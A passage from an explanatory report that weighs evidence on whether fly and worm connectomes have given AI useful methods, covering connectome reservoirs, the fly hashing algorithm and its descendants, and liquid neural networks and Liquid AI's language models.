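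Fly reservoirs have done somewhat better. *Imposing Connectome-Derived Topology on an Echo State Network* (Morra, 2022) used wiring from a female fly to predict a chaotic time series, a sequence that follows fixed rules but is hard to forecast. In all four sets of trials, the fly reservoir's errors varied less than those of ordinary reservoirs, and in some sets they were also lower. *The Drosophila Connectome as a Computational Reservoir for Time-Series Prediction* (Costi, Hadjiivanov and colleagues, 2025) reports that fly reservoirs overfit less, meaning their performance holds up better on data they weren't trained on. To keep the network manageable, the study used only the best-connected neurons, so the network no longer matched any complete circuit in the fly.

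According to Churchland and colleagues, another study found that wiring from the fly's lateral horn, a region that processes smells, let one reservoir do several tasks over a wider range of settings than random wiring did. *Non-random brain connectome wiring enables robust and efficient neural network function* also reports that fly wiring makes networks more robust than random wiring of equal sparsity. This comparison rules out sparsity as the explanation, but not the number of connections each neuron has or the rescaling effect that Churchland and colleagues found in the worm.

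A larger comparison suggests that general features of a network matter more than the animal it comes from. *Complex topological features of reservoirs shape learning performances* (2022) made reservoirs from 45 connectomes of eight species, including worms, flies, mice and humans, and tested each on predicting the next value in a series. Performance was unrelated to the number of neurons in the animal's brain. According to *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026), the features that did predict performance in that study were modularity (how far a network divides into tightly connected groups) and link density (the share of possible connections that are present).

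The same paper describes an earlier experiment with a reservoir based on human brain wiring. The human reservoir beat 1,000 rewired versions on memory when its activity was on the edge between dying out and becoming chaotic. On either side of that edge, the rewired versions did better unless the researchers penalized them for the length of their connections. Long connections take up space and use energy in a brain but mostly don't in software, so wiring that is excellent for an animal may be a poor choice for a program.

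### Small circuits in swimmers, image classifiers and robots

In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Embodied Control* (2022), Bhattasali, Zador and Engel turned the worm's movement circuit, rather than its whole wiring map, into a controller for a simulated swimmer made of jointed segments. The controller eventually swam about as well as conventional networks, but learned from much less experience and had far fewer parameters. Fixing which connections excite and which inhibit proved essential for learning. This is a plausible case of biology helping an engineer, but the circuit moves a long, thin body by bending it from side to side, and the swimmer has the same kind of body.

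Worm circuits have been less useful for recognising images. *Biological connectomes as a representation for the architecture of artificial neural networks* (2022) found that networks based on the worm's movement circuit beat randomly connected ones. But on tasks such as image classification, they did much worse than general-purpose networks with denser connections, a comparison that matters more to an engineer choosing a classifier.

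*An Artificial Neural Network for Image Classification Inspired by Aversive Olfactory Learning* (2024) bases an image classifier on the circuit worms use to learn to avoid a smell, and reports that it is more accurate than a version with a randomised circuit. But the design also draws on LeNet, an early convolutional network that could already classify images, so the worm circuit is at most an improvement to a method that works without it.

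*ElegansNet* (Bardozzo, Terlizzi and colleagues, 2023) reports 99.99% accuracy for a worm-wired network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. That is about one mistake in 10,000 images, but a larger share of the dataset's labels is wrong. A mistake in the evaluation, such as test images getting into the training data, is a more likely explanation than a breakthrough from worm wiring.

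Zhang, Lin and Lu (2026), in *FlyCNS*, took only two numbers from the fly's wiring. Their simulated four-legged robot has a controller for each leg and a central coordinator, with limited communication between them. From the map of the female fly's brain and nerve cord, Zhang and colleagues calculated how varied the connections are in each direction between body and brain. They used the result to set a mild preference for sending 55% of messages up to the coordinator and 45% down to the legs.

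Under the tightest communication limit, the robot using the fly's numbers scored 0.88 out of 1 for following commands, with 22% of the full amount of communication. A robot that learned when to send messages without the fly's numbers scored 0.44, and one that sent them on a fixed schedule scored 0.55. At first sight, the connectome seems to have helped a lot.

But the fly's numbers probably weren't responsible. The successful robot sent only 44% of the traffic up to the coordinator, so it favored the opposite direction from the fly. The robot trained without the fly's numbers sent 50% up, which is closer to the recommended 55%. Zhang and colleagues could have checked this simply by testing their full system without the preference or with a different pair of numbers, but they did neither.

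### What remained after the controls

| Study | Animal wiring and task | Closest control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* | Fly brain, walking | Degree-preserving rewiring without counts or signs | Fly better; wiring explains about half the gap on the sharpest turn and most of it elsewhere |
| Cho and colleagues | Fly brain and nerve cord, cognitive tasks | Up to 20 degree-preserving rewirings | Fly better |
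| Dhiman | Fly visual system, direction of motion | Five partly rewired networks, same degrees | No advantage in the first ten training steps |
| Garcia-Duran and colleagues | Fly visual system, collisions | Equal number of connections, many more trainable parameters | No advantage in accuracy or efficiency |
| Mahzarnia and Jamshidi | Fly brain, navigation | Small-world network with more parameters | Fly mostly better, from one training run each |
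| Churchland and colleagues | Worm reservoir, memory and related tests | Rewired connections and shuffled weights | Worm worse on average but less sensitive to settings |
| Morra | Fly reservoir, chaotic series | Ordinary reservoirs | Fly always steadier, sometimes more accurate |
| *Biological connectomes as a representation for the architecture of artificial neural networks* | Worm movement circuit, several tasks | Random wiring | Worm better than random, but much worse than dense networks on images |
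| Zhang and colleagues | Two numbers from the fly, four-legged robot | No version of the full system without those numbers | Contribution of the fly unknown |

Some of the benefits in these studies clearly don't depend on copying an animal's wiring, since sparse connections reduce computation whatever their source. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi's fly network needs 3.9 million multiplications per step and the small-world network 5.6 million, compared with 11.6 million for MobileNet and 18.1 million for EfficientNet. Fewer multiplications don't guarantee a faster program, because computers often handle scattered connections less efficiently than dense blocks of numbers.

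The fly vision model and both of Garcia-Duran and colleagues' controls coped well with flicker and noise, probably because their slow neurons average the input over time. A convolutional network also became more resistant to these disturbances when the team gave it five or ten video frames instead of two. Fly wiring wasn't necessary for this, and engineers have long known that using several frames helps.

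A match between the circuit and the task explains only some of the results. This explanation fits the swimmer well, but it fits FlyGM less well because FlyWire doesn't include the nerve cord. It hardly fits Cho and colleagues' experiment, because their tasks were designed for humans. Cho and colleagues' result and FlyGM's are the best evidence that fly wiring has some useful feature beyond sparsity and the number of connections per neuron.

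Neither study has identified the feature. Two-way connections are one candidate, since Cho and colleagues' rewiring removed nearly all of them. But Churchland and colleagues cite evidence that strong two-way connections reduce memory in reservoirs, because they raise the spectral radius, which requires weakening all the weights. Two-way connections might therefore help a trained network but harm one with fixed weights.

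Repeating the FlyGM experiment with another fly's wiring map would also help. If the advantage remains, it must come from something flies share, which is more likely to be a principle an engineer could state.

### How small these tests are

All the bodies and robots above are simulated, and the networks are tiny by current AI standards. Mahzarnia and Jamshidi's fly network has about 4 million trained parameters. PaLM, a 2022 language model, had 540 billion, or about 130,000 times as many. The tasks are also simpler. CIFAR-10 photographs are 32 pixels wide, and predicting the next value in a chaotic series is much easier than writing a working program or proving a theorem.

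Even where fly wiring performs better, it isn't yet the practical choice. FlyGM takes longer per step and uses more memory than an ordinary controller. A connectome also has a fixed size, so a developer can't make it a thousand times larger, as they could with a transformer. They would first need a rule for generating more wiring of the same kind, and nobody has extracted one from these experiments.

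## Algorithms drawn from the fly's smell circuit

The best candidate so far for a computational principle that AI has taken from the fly comes from the circuit that flies use to remember smells. In 2017, three researchers turned a description of this circuit into a method for searching large databases, and others have since adapted the method to other tasks, including fine-tuning language models. The experiments on whole-brain wiring haven't yet given engineers a rule they can use without the wiring.

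### How a fly labels a smell

A fly has about 50 types of smell receptor neuron, each sensitive to different chemicals. All the neurons of one type connect to the same small structure, called a glomerulus, so a smell first reaches the brain as about 50 firing rates. Inhibition evens out the total activity, which keeps a strong dose of a smell from resembling a different smell.

Projection neurons carry these signals to the mushroom body, the fly's memory centre, which has about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain. Each Kenyon cell adds up the input from about six glomeruli. The Kenyon cells excite a single large neuron, APL, which inhibits them all, so only the 5% with the strongest input, about 100 cells, keep firing and act as a tag for the smell.

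The tag matters for learning because, as in Asis's model, punishment weakens only the synapses of the active Kenyon cells. Two unrelated smells activate few of the same cells, so learning about one barely affects the other. Projection neurons couldn't serve as the tag because most of them respond to most smells.

### The fly hash

A program searching billions of images for ones similar to a given image can't compare them all in full. Locality-sensitive hashing, which dates from 1998, gives each item a short code, or hash, so that similar items tend to get similar codes. The program then compares only the codes. In the standard version, it multiplies each of an item's *d* numbers by a random number drawn from a bell curve and adds up the results. A code of length *k* requires *k* of these calculations, called random projections.

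Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017), in *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem*, noticed that the fly does something similar with smells. Their version works as follows:

1. Adjust each item's numbers so that all items have the same average.
2. Create *m* artificial Kenyon cells, and let each add up a random 10% of the numbers. The choice stays the same for every item.
3. Keep the *k* highest totals and set the rest to zero.
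4. Treat items with similar remaining totals as similar.

In this invented example, eight cells each add two of five inputs. Smell A is (9, 1, 5, 2, 3), smell B is (8, 2, 5, 1, 4) and smell C is (1, 8, 3, 6, 2).

| Cell | Inputs it adds | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First and third | 14 | 13 | 4 |
| 2 | First and fifth | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| 3 | Second and fourth | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| 4 | Second and third | 6 | 7 | 11 |
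| 5 | Fourth and fifth | 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 6 | First and second | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 7 | Third and fifth | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| 8 | Second and fifth | 4 | 6 | 10 |

If only the top two cells stay active, A and B both get the tag {1, 2}, while C gets {3, 4}. A fly that learned to avoid A would therefore also avoid B, but not C.

In *Supplementary Materials for A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem*, Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the second step tends to preserve distances. If each cell samples each input with probability *p*, the expected squared distance between two items' sets of totals is

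*m* × *p* × [(1 − *p*) × (squared distance between the items) + *p* × (difference between their sums)²].

The first step gives every item the same sum (20 in the example), so the last term is zero and the new distance is proportional to the old one. The proof doesn't cover the third step, but experiments showed that it helps.

### The original comparison, and a later one

Dasgupta and colleagues took 10,000 items from each of several standard collections of images and words, and measured how well each method found an item's 200 nearest neighbours. A standard projection takes 2*d* operations, because the program multiplies and adds every number. An artificial Kenyon cell takes 0.1*d*, so the fly method can use 20 cells for the same number of operations as one projection. With operations held equal and codes of length four on one image collection, keeping the four highest totals scored 32.4%,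 while keeping four random ones, which amounts to the standard method, scored 17.7%.

The best-known result came from using many more cells, ten for every input number. On handwritten digits, again with codes of length four, the fly method scored 44.8% and the standard method scored 16.0%.

In that second comparison, the fly method did about 98 times as much arithmetic on the digits as the standard method (Senge 2026, *A Connectome Test of the Fly Hashing Algorithm*). Senge reran the experiment and also found roughly a threefold lead for the fly method, though the exact scores differed. But when Senge gave the standard method enough extra projections to match the fly method's arithmetic, the standard method did better on every collection. The fly hash therefore gives better results for the same number of active cells, but not for the same amount of arithmetic. This could be useful on neuromorphic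 chips, where active units may use more resources than arithmetic, but nobody has measured it there.

The two methods perform more similarly when the standard method stores each projection as a single bit instead of a full number. In that comparison, on simulated mixtures of smells and with both methods using the same amount of arithmetic, the fly hash did better for tags of 32 or more cells and worse for shorter ones.

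### Novelty filters and learned tags

In 2018, the same three researchers and a colleague proposed that the mushroom body also works as a novelty filter. It resembles a Bloom filter, a compact record that programmers use to check whether an item has appeared before. Each time a smell activates a Kenyon cell, the cell's output synapse weakens, so a familiar smell produces a weak response.

Senge tested a simplified version of the filter in which each cell's output weight is 1 minus the share of stored items that activated it. An item's novelty is the average weight of the cells it activates. If the filter has stored only smell A from the example, cells 1 and 2 have a weight of 0 and the others have a weight of 1. B then scores 0, as if it were familiar, and C scores 1. The results were modest with thousands of stored items. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the filter scored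 0.74 at telling new digits from familiar ones and 0.56 at the same task with smells.

*A neural theory for counting memories* extends the idea from recognising a smell to counting how often the fly has smelled it. The theory is based on a data structure that computer scientists already used to count events in a stream, so in this case the method went from computing to biology.

Other descendants of the fly hash learn their connections from data instead of sampling at random. Ryali, Hopfield and colleagues (2020) did this in *Bio-Inspired Hashing for Unsupervised Similarity Search*, keeping the expansion and the competition between cells. In 2021, Liang and colleagues used learned connections to produce word embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. Learning can fit the tags to the data, but it gives up the fly hash's main convenience of working without training.

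### Learning new things without forgetting old ones

Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they learn new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sparse tags should help, because each new item changes only the few synapses that its active cells use. *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies* (2021) tested this on 20 classes of images that arrived two at a time. After ten classes, the fly-based model was 86% accurate. Three methods designed to prevent forgetting scored 77%, 69% and 58%, and an ordinary network scored 19%. After all 20 classes, the fly-based model led all of them by at least 19 points and was 11 points behind a network trained on every class at once.

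More recent systems start from a large pretrained image network and leave it frozen. *Fly-CL* (Zou, Zang and colleagues, 2025) passes the network's output to 10,000 artificial Kenyon cells, each of which samples 300 values, and keeps the 3,000 cells with the largest totals. Ridge regression, a standard way of fitting weights while keeping them small, then trains a readout to name the classes. The table shows overall accuracy and training time per task, excluding the time the frozen network takes.

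| Method | CIFAR-100 photographs | Bird species | VTAB, a mixed collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanPAC | 94.2%, 84.4 s | 92.7%, 33.8 s | 94.2%, 61.4 s |
| F-OAL | 92.0%, 57.1 s | 91.1%, 2.0 s | 94.7%, 1.0 s |
| Fly-CL | 93.9%, 5.4 s | 93.8%, 0.4 s | 96.5%, 0.3 s |

Fly-CL is fast, but little of its speed comes from imitating the fly. Zou and colleagues compared each step with a plain version of the same step on the bird photographs. Together, their improvements saved 7.57 seconds per task. Of that, 7.20 seconds came from a quicker method, published by statisticians in 1979, for choosing how strongly the ridge regression should shrink the weights. The two changes that resemble the fly's circuit, sampling fewer inputs and keeping fewer cells active, saved a total of 0.27 seconds.

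The expansion helps accuracy, which fell when Zou and colleagues removed it. But RanPAC, published in 2023, already expanded its inputs at random. Fly-CL's accuracy rose as each cell sampled more inputs, so sparse sampling saves time but loses some accuracy. Fly-CL also keeps 30% of its cells active, a much larger share than in a fly.

One of Fly-CL's lead authors also co-wrote *Enhancing Pretrained Model-based Continual Representation Learning via Guided Random Projection* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which discusses the same family of methods without referring to the fly. The paper justifies wide random layers with mathematics that dates back to 1965. It also improves on random sampling by keeping only random units that suit the first task, which raised final accuracy from 47.3% to 53.6% on a hard set of photographs.

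*FlyPrompt* (Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a random expansion to choose which of several small add-on modules handles an image. Each module averages its readout over short and long periods, an idea based on groups of Kenyon cells that support short- and long-term memory. The system beat earlier methods by up to 12.43% on one benchmark. But it shares little with the fly hash beyond expansion, because it connects every input to every unit with weights drawn from a bell curve, and its units don't compete to stay active.

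### Fine-tuning language models

The fly-derived algorithm closest to current AI is a variant of LoRA, a common way to adapt a language model by training few parameters. LoRA freezes the model's weights and adds a small correction made from two thin matrices. The first compresses the input to a few numbers, and the second turns those numbers into a change in the output. *FlyLoRA* (Zou, Zang and colleagues, 2025) makes the first matrix sparse, random and fixed, and trains only the second. The first matrix produces 32 numbers, and only the eight largest in magnitude pass to the second.

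They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from 2024. The table shows scores on general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval, one attempt per problem).

| Method | Trainable parameters in use | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA with 8 numbers | 0.26% | 36.5% | 55.3% | 29.1% |
| LoRA with 32 numbers | 1.03% | 38.9% | 56.3% | 30.4% |
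| FlyLoRA, 8 of 32 | 0.13% | 40.9% | 58.8% | 36.9% |

FlyLoRA's advantage was larger when Zou and colleagues merged corrections trained on different subjects into one model. Mathematics accuracy fell to 37.0% with FlyLoRA and to 24.8% with the larger LoRA. The fixed random matrices seem to provide this benefit. Two of them usually point in nearly perpendicular directions, so the corrections interfere less. Training the first matrix instead of fixing it hardly changed MMLU accuracy before merging, but lowered accuracy after merging from 38.9% to 34.4%.

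It is harder to credit the fly for FlyLoRA's performance. The fly's Kenyon cell layer expands its input about 40-fold, while FlyLoRA compresses thousands of numbers into 32. FlyLoRA freezes its first matrix, but earlier variants of LoRA had already done that. FlyLoRA also relies on a balancing rule from earlier language models, which keeps the same few of the 32 numbers from being selected every time. Without that rule, its MMLU score fell to 37.6%, below the larger LoRA's. *NeuroLoRA* (2026), which builds on FlyLoRA, criticizes it for copying the circuit's fixed structure but not its changing activity.

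### Is the sampling really random?

The facts behind the fly hash came from dyes and recordings. The figure of six random inputs per Kenyon cell comes from a 2013 study by Sophie Caron and colleagues. *Mapping Kenyon cell inputs in Drosophila using dye electroporation* describes the dye method, in which an experimenter labels one Kenyon cell, fills the projection neurons connected to it with dye, and traces them back to their glomeruli. Studies from 2008 to 2014 showed that only a few Kenyon cells respond to each smell. The complete map of the adult mushroom body came in 2020, and FlyWire in 2024.

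The maps mostly confirmed the earlier picture. *The connectome of the adult Drosophila mushroom body provides insights into function* reports an average of 5.6 input sites per Kenyon cell. But it also cites an analysis of electron microscope images in which certain inputs connected to the same cells more often than expected by chance. These include inputs that carry food smells, according to *Drosophila olfaction*, a review.

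Chance still plays a large part in which inputs Kenyon cells receive. *Evolution of connectivity architecture in the Drosophila mushroom body* finds randomised input in three related fly species. *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* reports that visual Kenyon cells also sample at random, but from a select group. Only 469 of the 7,851 candidate neurons in FlyWire supply them, directly or indirectly.

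If evolution had tuned the wiring's departures from chance for similarity search, the real wiring should make a better hash than random wiring. Senge tested this on seven brain halves from four connectomes, comparing each with randomly rewired versions that kept every neuron's number of connections. Across 168 combinations of brain half, dataset and tag length, the real wiring was typically 1.6% worse, and it was worse in 134.

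The most connected glomerulus also reaches about 17 times as many Kenyon cells as the least connected. In Senge's model, giving glomeruli equal shares of the connections improved retrieval by about 4 to 6%. The uneven shares are similar in all four flies, so they may help with something else, such as recognising food. But for an engineer building a fly hash, generating the connections at random works better than copying them from a connectome.

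### Spillover from neuroscience, but not from emulation

There is a good case for calling this spillover from fly neuroscience, because a programmer can follow the rule without knowing anything about flies and it is clear how the idea passed from one field to the other. Stevens was studying how flies attach behaviours to smells. When he described the circuit, Navlakha recognised a similarity search, according to Nautilus' *What Tech Can Learn from the Fruit Fly's Search Algorithm*. Stevens told the Salk Institute (2017) that the result was a proof of principle that engineers can borrow the brain's methods.

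The fly hash combined mostly familiar parts in a new way. Sharma and Navlakha (2018), in *Improving Similarity Search with High-dimensional Locality-sensitive Hashing*, list earlier hashes that used sparse projections or competition between units, though none combined them as the fly does. Navlakha could recognise a hash in the fly because computer scientists had already invented hashing, as Gershman's argument would predict. RanPAC and similar methods suggest that AI would have had wide random layers without the fly, though perhaps not the whole combination.

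The case for crediting emulation with the algorithm is very weak. Dasgupta and colleagues published seven years before FlyWire and used no simulation of a fly brain. Details from the later connectomes made the algorithm slightly worse. Engineers needed a correct, paragraph-length summary of the circuit, which older methods had already supplied.

The part borrowed from the fly also doesn't include learning. In 2017, Dasgupta and colleagues said that how the fly learns from its tags was an open problem, and Fly-CL uses ridge regression for this step. Zou and colleagues show that a plausible synaptic rule would reach the same weights, but they designed the rule and didn't measure it in a fly.

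No AI developer appears to have reported using the fly hash or its descendants in a deployed system. The Salk Institute's *Brain Inspired Algorithms for Improving Similarity Search* (2018) offered the method for licensing, listed a patent application, and claimed results 50 to 100% more accurate than conventional hashing. The known uses are in research. *Using DenseFly algorithm for cell searching on massive scRNA-seq datasets* applies fly-based hashes to finding cells with similar gene activity. *A Drosophila-inspired intelligent olfactory biomimetic sensing system for gas recognition* uses one to identify gases, expanding 16 sensor values to 640 and keeping the top 32. A company could be using the method without announcing it, but a search team that tested it would probably have found, as Senge did, that ordinary projections work better for the same amount of arithmetic.

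## Liquid neural networks and the worm

Liquid neural networks are much better known than the fly hash. BBC Science Focus' *This tiny worm's brain could transform artificial intelligence. Here's how* reports that *C. elegans* inspired a new kind of AI that already runs on drones and self-driving cars. Several of the inventors founded Liquid AI, which makes small language models for phones and laptops. The worm influenced the early networks, but the company's own reports show that its recent language models don't contain the liquid neuron.

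### The liquid neuron

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, built their neuron from two older pieces of biophysics. One is the leaky membrane, and the other is the kind of chemical synapse used in modWorm, which pulls the voltage towards a fixed value. Together they give

d*x*/d*t* = −(1/τ + *f*) × *x* + *f* × *A*.

Here *x* is the neuron's state, and *A* is the value the synapses pull it towards. A small neural network computes *f*, the strength of the pull, from the input and the states of the neurons. The time constant τ sets how fast the neuron responds when *f* is zero.

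The pull *f* appears twice. In the last term it moves *x* towards *A*, and in the first it adds to the leak, which makes the neuron respond faster. The effective time constant is

τ / (1 + τ × *f*).

This is why the inventors call the neuron liquid. In an older type of continuous-time network, the input changes the value a neuron moves toward, but τ alone sets how quickly it gets there.

To run the network, a program advances time in small steps of length Δ:

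new *x* = (*x* + Δ × *f* × *A*) / (1 + Δ × (1/τ + *f*)).

Suppose τ is 2 seconds, *A* is 1, each step lasts half a second and the neuron starts at 0. The table shows its state over two steps for a weak input and a strong one, with *f* held constant for simplicity.

| | Weak input (*f* = 0.5) | Strong input (*f* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Effective time constant | 1 second | 0.5 seconds |
| Value it would eventually reach | 0.50 | 0.75 |
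| After the first step | (0 + 0.25) / 1.5 = 0.17 | (0 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.38 |
| After the second step | (0.17 + 0.25) / 1.5 = 0.28 | (0.38 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.56 |
| Share of the eventual value reached | 56% | 75% |

The strong input takes the neuron to a higher value and gets it there sooner. With a fixed time constant, both neurons would have covered the same share of the distance after two steps. Hasani and colleagues also prove that *x* always stays within a range set by 0 and *A*, so even a huge input can't make the network's activity grow without limit.

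The update rule is a weighted average of the old state, zero and *A*, and the input sets the weight on *A*. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network from the 1990s, already did something similar. Their gates use the input to control how much new information the network adds to its state and, since about 2000, how much of the old state it keeps.

The liquid network beat an LSTM on four of seven prediction tasks and lost narrowly on the other three. Its biggest win was in forecasting traffic, where its squared error was 0.099 and the LSTM's was 0.169. Language models have to learn many connections between distant parts of a long sequence, and Hasani and colleagues acknowledge that their network isn't the obvious choice for this. They also acknowledge that it needs more time and memory than simpler continuous-time models.

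### From the tap reflex to a steering wheel

The worm's part in liquid neural networks began with its reflex to move backwards or forwards when someone taps its dish. Four kinds of touch neuron pass the signal to four classes of interneuron, which excite and inhibit one another and drive the motor neurons for each direction. In 1996, Stephen Wicks, Chris Roehrig and Catharine Rankin simulated this circuit to predict what its synapses do.

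Lechner, Grosu and Hasani (2017), in *Worm-level Control through Search-based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the circuit's layout and used a search algorithm to adjust the properties of its neurons and synapses until it could balance an inverted pendulum, a standard test for controllers. They report that it did as well as existing methods. The task suits the circuit because balancing a pole on a cart also requires repeatedly choosing between moving forwards and backwards. Two papers from 2018, *Neuronal Circuit Policies* and *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, extended the approach to other reinforcement learning tasks and simple robots.

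These controllers are connectome-constrained models, so the research behind liquid networks did include simulations of worm wiring. The next step kept much less of that wiring. In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020) designed a network to keep a car in its lane. The network follows the general plan of a worm circuit, with signals passing from sensory neurons to interneurons, then to command neurons, then to a motor neuron. But a program chooses the individual connections at random within that plan.

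The network has 19 control neurons and 253 synapses, about a quarter of the 969 it would have if every input and neuron connected to every neuron. A conventional convolutional network does most of the visual processing, first reducing the camera image to 32 numbers.

The team trained the network on recordings of a human driver, then had it steer a real car around a private track with narrow roads and no lane markings. They compared it with a convolutional network, an LSTM and an older continuous-time network, and added increasing amounts of noise to the input. The LSTM best predicted the human's steering from recordings, but it drove badly once there was noise, while the liquid network drove better.

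The whole system was also 63 times smaller than the convolutional network, and its control network was 970 times sparser than the LSTM's, according to Yuan (2020), a reporter for the AI news site Synced. In AIhub's *New sparse RNN architecture applied to autonomous vehicle control* (2020), Hasani said that the network attends to the kerb and the horizon, and that the team could identify each cell's role in any driving decision.

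These are good results for so small a network, but they don't show that the worm's layout helped. The rival networks differed from the liquid network in their neurons, wiring and size all at once. The road test didn't include liquid neurons in a different but equally sparse layout, which would have tested the layout, or ordinary neurons in the same layout, which would have tested the neuron equation. The team also chose by hand which stage of each network's training to use, partly by judging how well it would generalise.

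### A faster formula

Solving the liquid equation in small steps is slow. *Closed-form Continuous-time Neural Networks* (2021) replaces the steps with a formula that gives an approximate answer at once:

*x* = *s* × *g* + (1 − *s*) × *h*, where *s* = 1 / (1 + e^(*f* × *t*)).

Small trained networks compute *f*, *g* and *h*, and *t* is the time since the last observation. At first the neuron mixes *g* and *h* equally. If *f* is positive, the mix gradually shifts toward *h*, and a larger *f* makes it shift faster, so the input still sets the speed. *MTLiquid* (2026), which uses the formula for health monitoring, points out that irregular gaps between measurements need no special treatment, because *t* is another input.

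The formula makes the networks between 10 and 100,000 times faster to train and run than versions that need an equation solver. MIT EECS's *Solving brain dynamics gives rise to flexible machine-learning models* reports a 220-fold speedup on one medical prediction task with 8,000 patients. But little of the biology remains. The trained networks *g* and *h* replace the fixed value *A*, which stood for the voltage a synapse pulls towards.

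In 2023, Makram Chahine, Hasani and colleagues used human demonstrations to train networks to fly a drone to a target, then tested them in drastically changed surroundings. In *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, they report that both the original and the closed-form liquid networks kept finding the target, and that none of several other modern networks was as robust. The drone and car tests were research experiments, so they only weakly support the popular claim that liquid networks are already in use on such machines.

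Researchers still use the equation. *Liquid Fourier Latent Dynamics Networks for fast GPU-based numerical simulations* (2024) combines the closed-form version with worm-inspired wiring to simulate the heart, and *Liquid Gated Attention* (2026) uses a liquid gate inside an attention mechanism.

### What Liquid AI's models contain

Liquid AI announced its first language models in September 2024. Its announcement, *Liquid Foundation Models*, credits dynamical systems, signal processing and numerical linear algebra, and doesn't mention a worm. The company didn't release the models, so outsiders couldn't check what was in them. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) nevertheless says that they use liquid neural networks.

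The next generation, LFM2, is much better documented. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes an automated search for the best design. The team trained candidate networks, scored them on more than 50 tests of language ability, and measured their speed and memory use on a Samsung phone and an AMD laptop processor. The candidates included closed-form liquid networks and Liquid-S4, which adds liquid dynamics to a state-space model (a network that keeps a running summary of the input so far).

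The search could therefore have chosen the liquid neuron, and it didn't. At every model size, it settled on a mixture of attention and a simpler layer called a gated short convolution. In outline, this layer combines three neighbouring tokens (words or pieces of words) as follows:

*C*3 × (*w*1 × *B*1 × *h*1 + *w*2 × *B*2 × *h*2 + *w*3 × *B*3 × *h*3).

Here *h*1, *h*2 and *h*3 are the values of one feature for the three tokens, with *h*3 the newest. The layer computes the gates *B* and *C* from the tokens, so the input controls them, as in a liquid neuron. The weights *w* stay fixed after training. But the layer has no time constant, no leak and no value *A*, and it uses only the current token and the two before it.

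| Model | Gated short convolutions | Attention layers | Liquid time-constant layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-1.2B (2025) | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| LFM2-2.6B (2025) | 22 | 8 | 0 |
| LFM2-8B-A1B (2025) | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| LFM3-1.7B (2026) | 13 | 11 | 0 |

The LFM2.5 family came between LFM2 and LFM3. Its largest model has 40 layers and keeps the same mix of convolutions and attention, according to Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026). For LFM3, the company repeated its search with 14 combinations of device and software. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) reports that the best change was to replace some convolutions with a form of attention that looks back only 256 tokens. The company has released the weights of all these models, so anyone can check which layers they have.

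The search doesn't prove that liquid neurons are bad at language. LFM2's developers wanted fast replies on ordinary phone and laptop processors, which favour short convolutions, and a search for other hardware might have ended differently. But the company knew liquid networks well and had strong reasons to want them to succeed, so the result is still some evidence against them.

These models are strong for their size, so crediting the worm with their abilities would be a serious mistake. On AutomationBench, a test of multi-step work in business software, LFM3-1.7B scored 41.3, while Qwen3.5-9B, a model more than five times larger, scored 15.1. Someone who thought LFM3 ran on worm neurons would conclude that research on small animals' nervous systems had already contributed a lot to AI.

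### The equation, the wiring plan and the name

Liquid AI could have taken an equation, a wiring plan or just a name from the worm. Applying the five questions for judging spillover leads to a different conclusion about each.

| | Synapse equation | Layered wiring plan | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone state it without the animal? | Yes | Yes | It contains no method |
| Did it come from a connectome or simulation? | No, from older biophysics | Partly, from a mapped circuit | No |
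| Does it beat a matched control? | Mixed results on small tasks, and LFM2's search passed it over | The road test had no such control | Not applicable |
| Would AI have had it anyway? | Probably, since gated networks are older | Probably, since sparse layered networks are common | Not applicable |
| Has anyone adopted it? | In research, but not in LFM2 or LFM3 | In research | Yes |

The equation has the strongest claim to be a computational principle, but it isn't a discovery about worms. It builds on a neuron equation that MIT EECS dates to 1907, decades before anyone mapped a worm's nervous system. For the synapse, Hasani and colleagues cite a textbook and the 1996 simulation of the tap reflex by Wicks and colleagues. That citation is the equation's closest link to a connectome simulation, but Wicks and colleagues used the synapse formula to build their simulation and didn't learn it from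 the result. Hasani and colleagues call the connection to small animals loose, and they also justify their equation by its resemblance to a method for analysing human brain scans.

The wiring plan depends more on the connectome, because researchers had to learn which worm neurons connect before anyone could copy their arrangement. But a circuit diagram is enough to show that signals run from sensory neurons through command neurons to motor neurons. The pole-balancing controller used the worm's circuit, while the driving network needed only this general plan, which could be found without simulating a worm.

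The name "liquid" has the least to do with the worm. It describes a time constant that varies, and the company says its own name honours its roots in "dynamic and adaptive learning systems".

### How much credit the worm deserves

The developers say LFM2 takes more than its name from liquid neural networks. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2* says that liquid neurons led the team to a broader idea, the linear input-varying operator, which is any layer that multiplies its input by a table of weights computed from that same input. By this account, the search then found the most efficient way to let the input change the computation. The *LFM2 Technical Report* also credits liquid networks with inspiring how the model adapts its processing to its input.

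A sceptic can reply that the broader idea covers too much to trace a model back to the worm. Liquid AI itself counts attention as a linear input-varying operator, which would make every transformer liquid. The *LFM2 Technical Report* also points to closer relatives of the gated short convolution, including parts of the earlier language models H3, Hyena and Mamba. Other companies had already combined short convolutions with attention, usually alongside a third kind of layer, and LFM2's developers mainly found that they could leave out that third kind.

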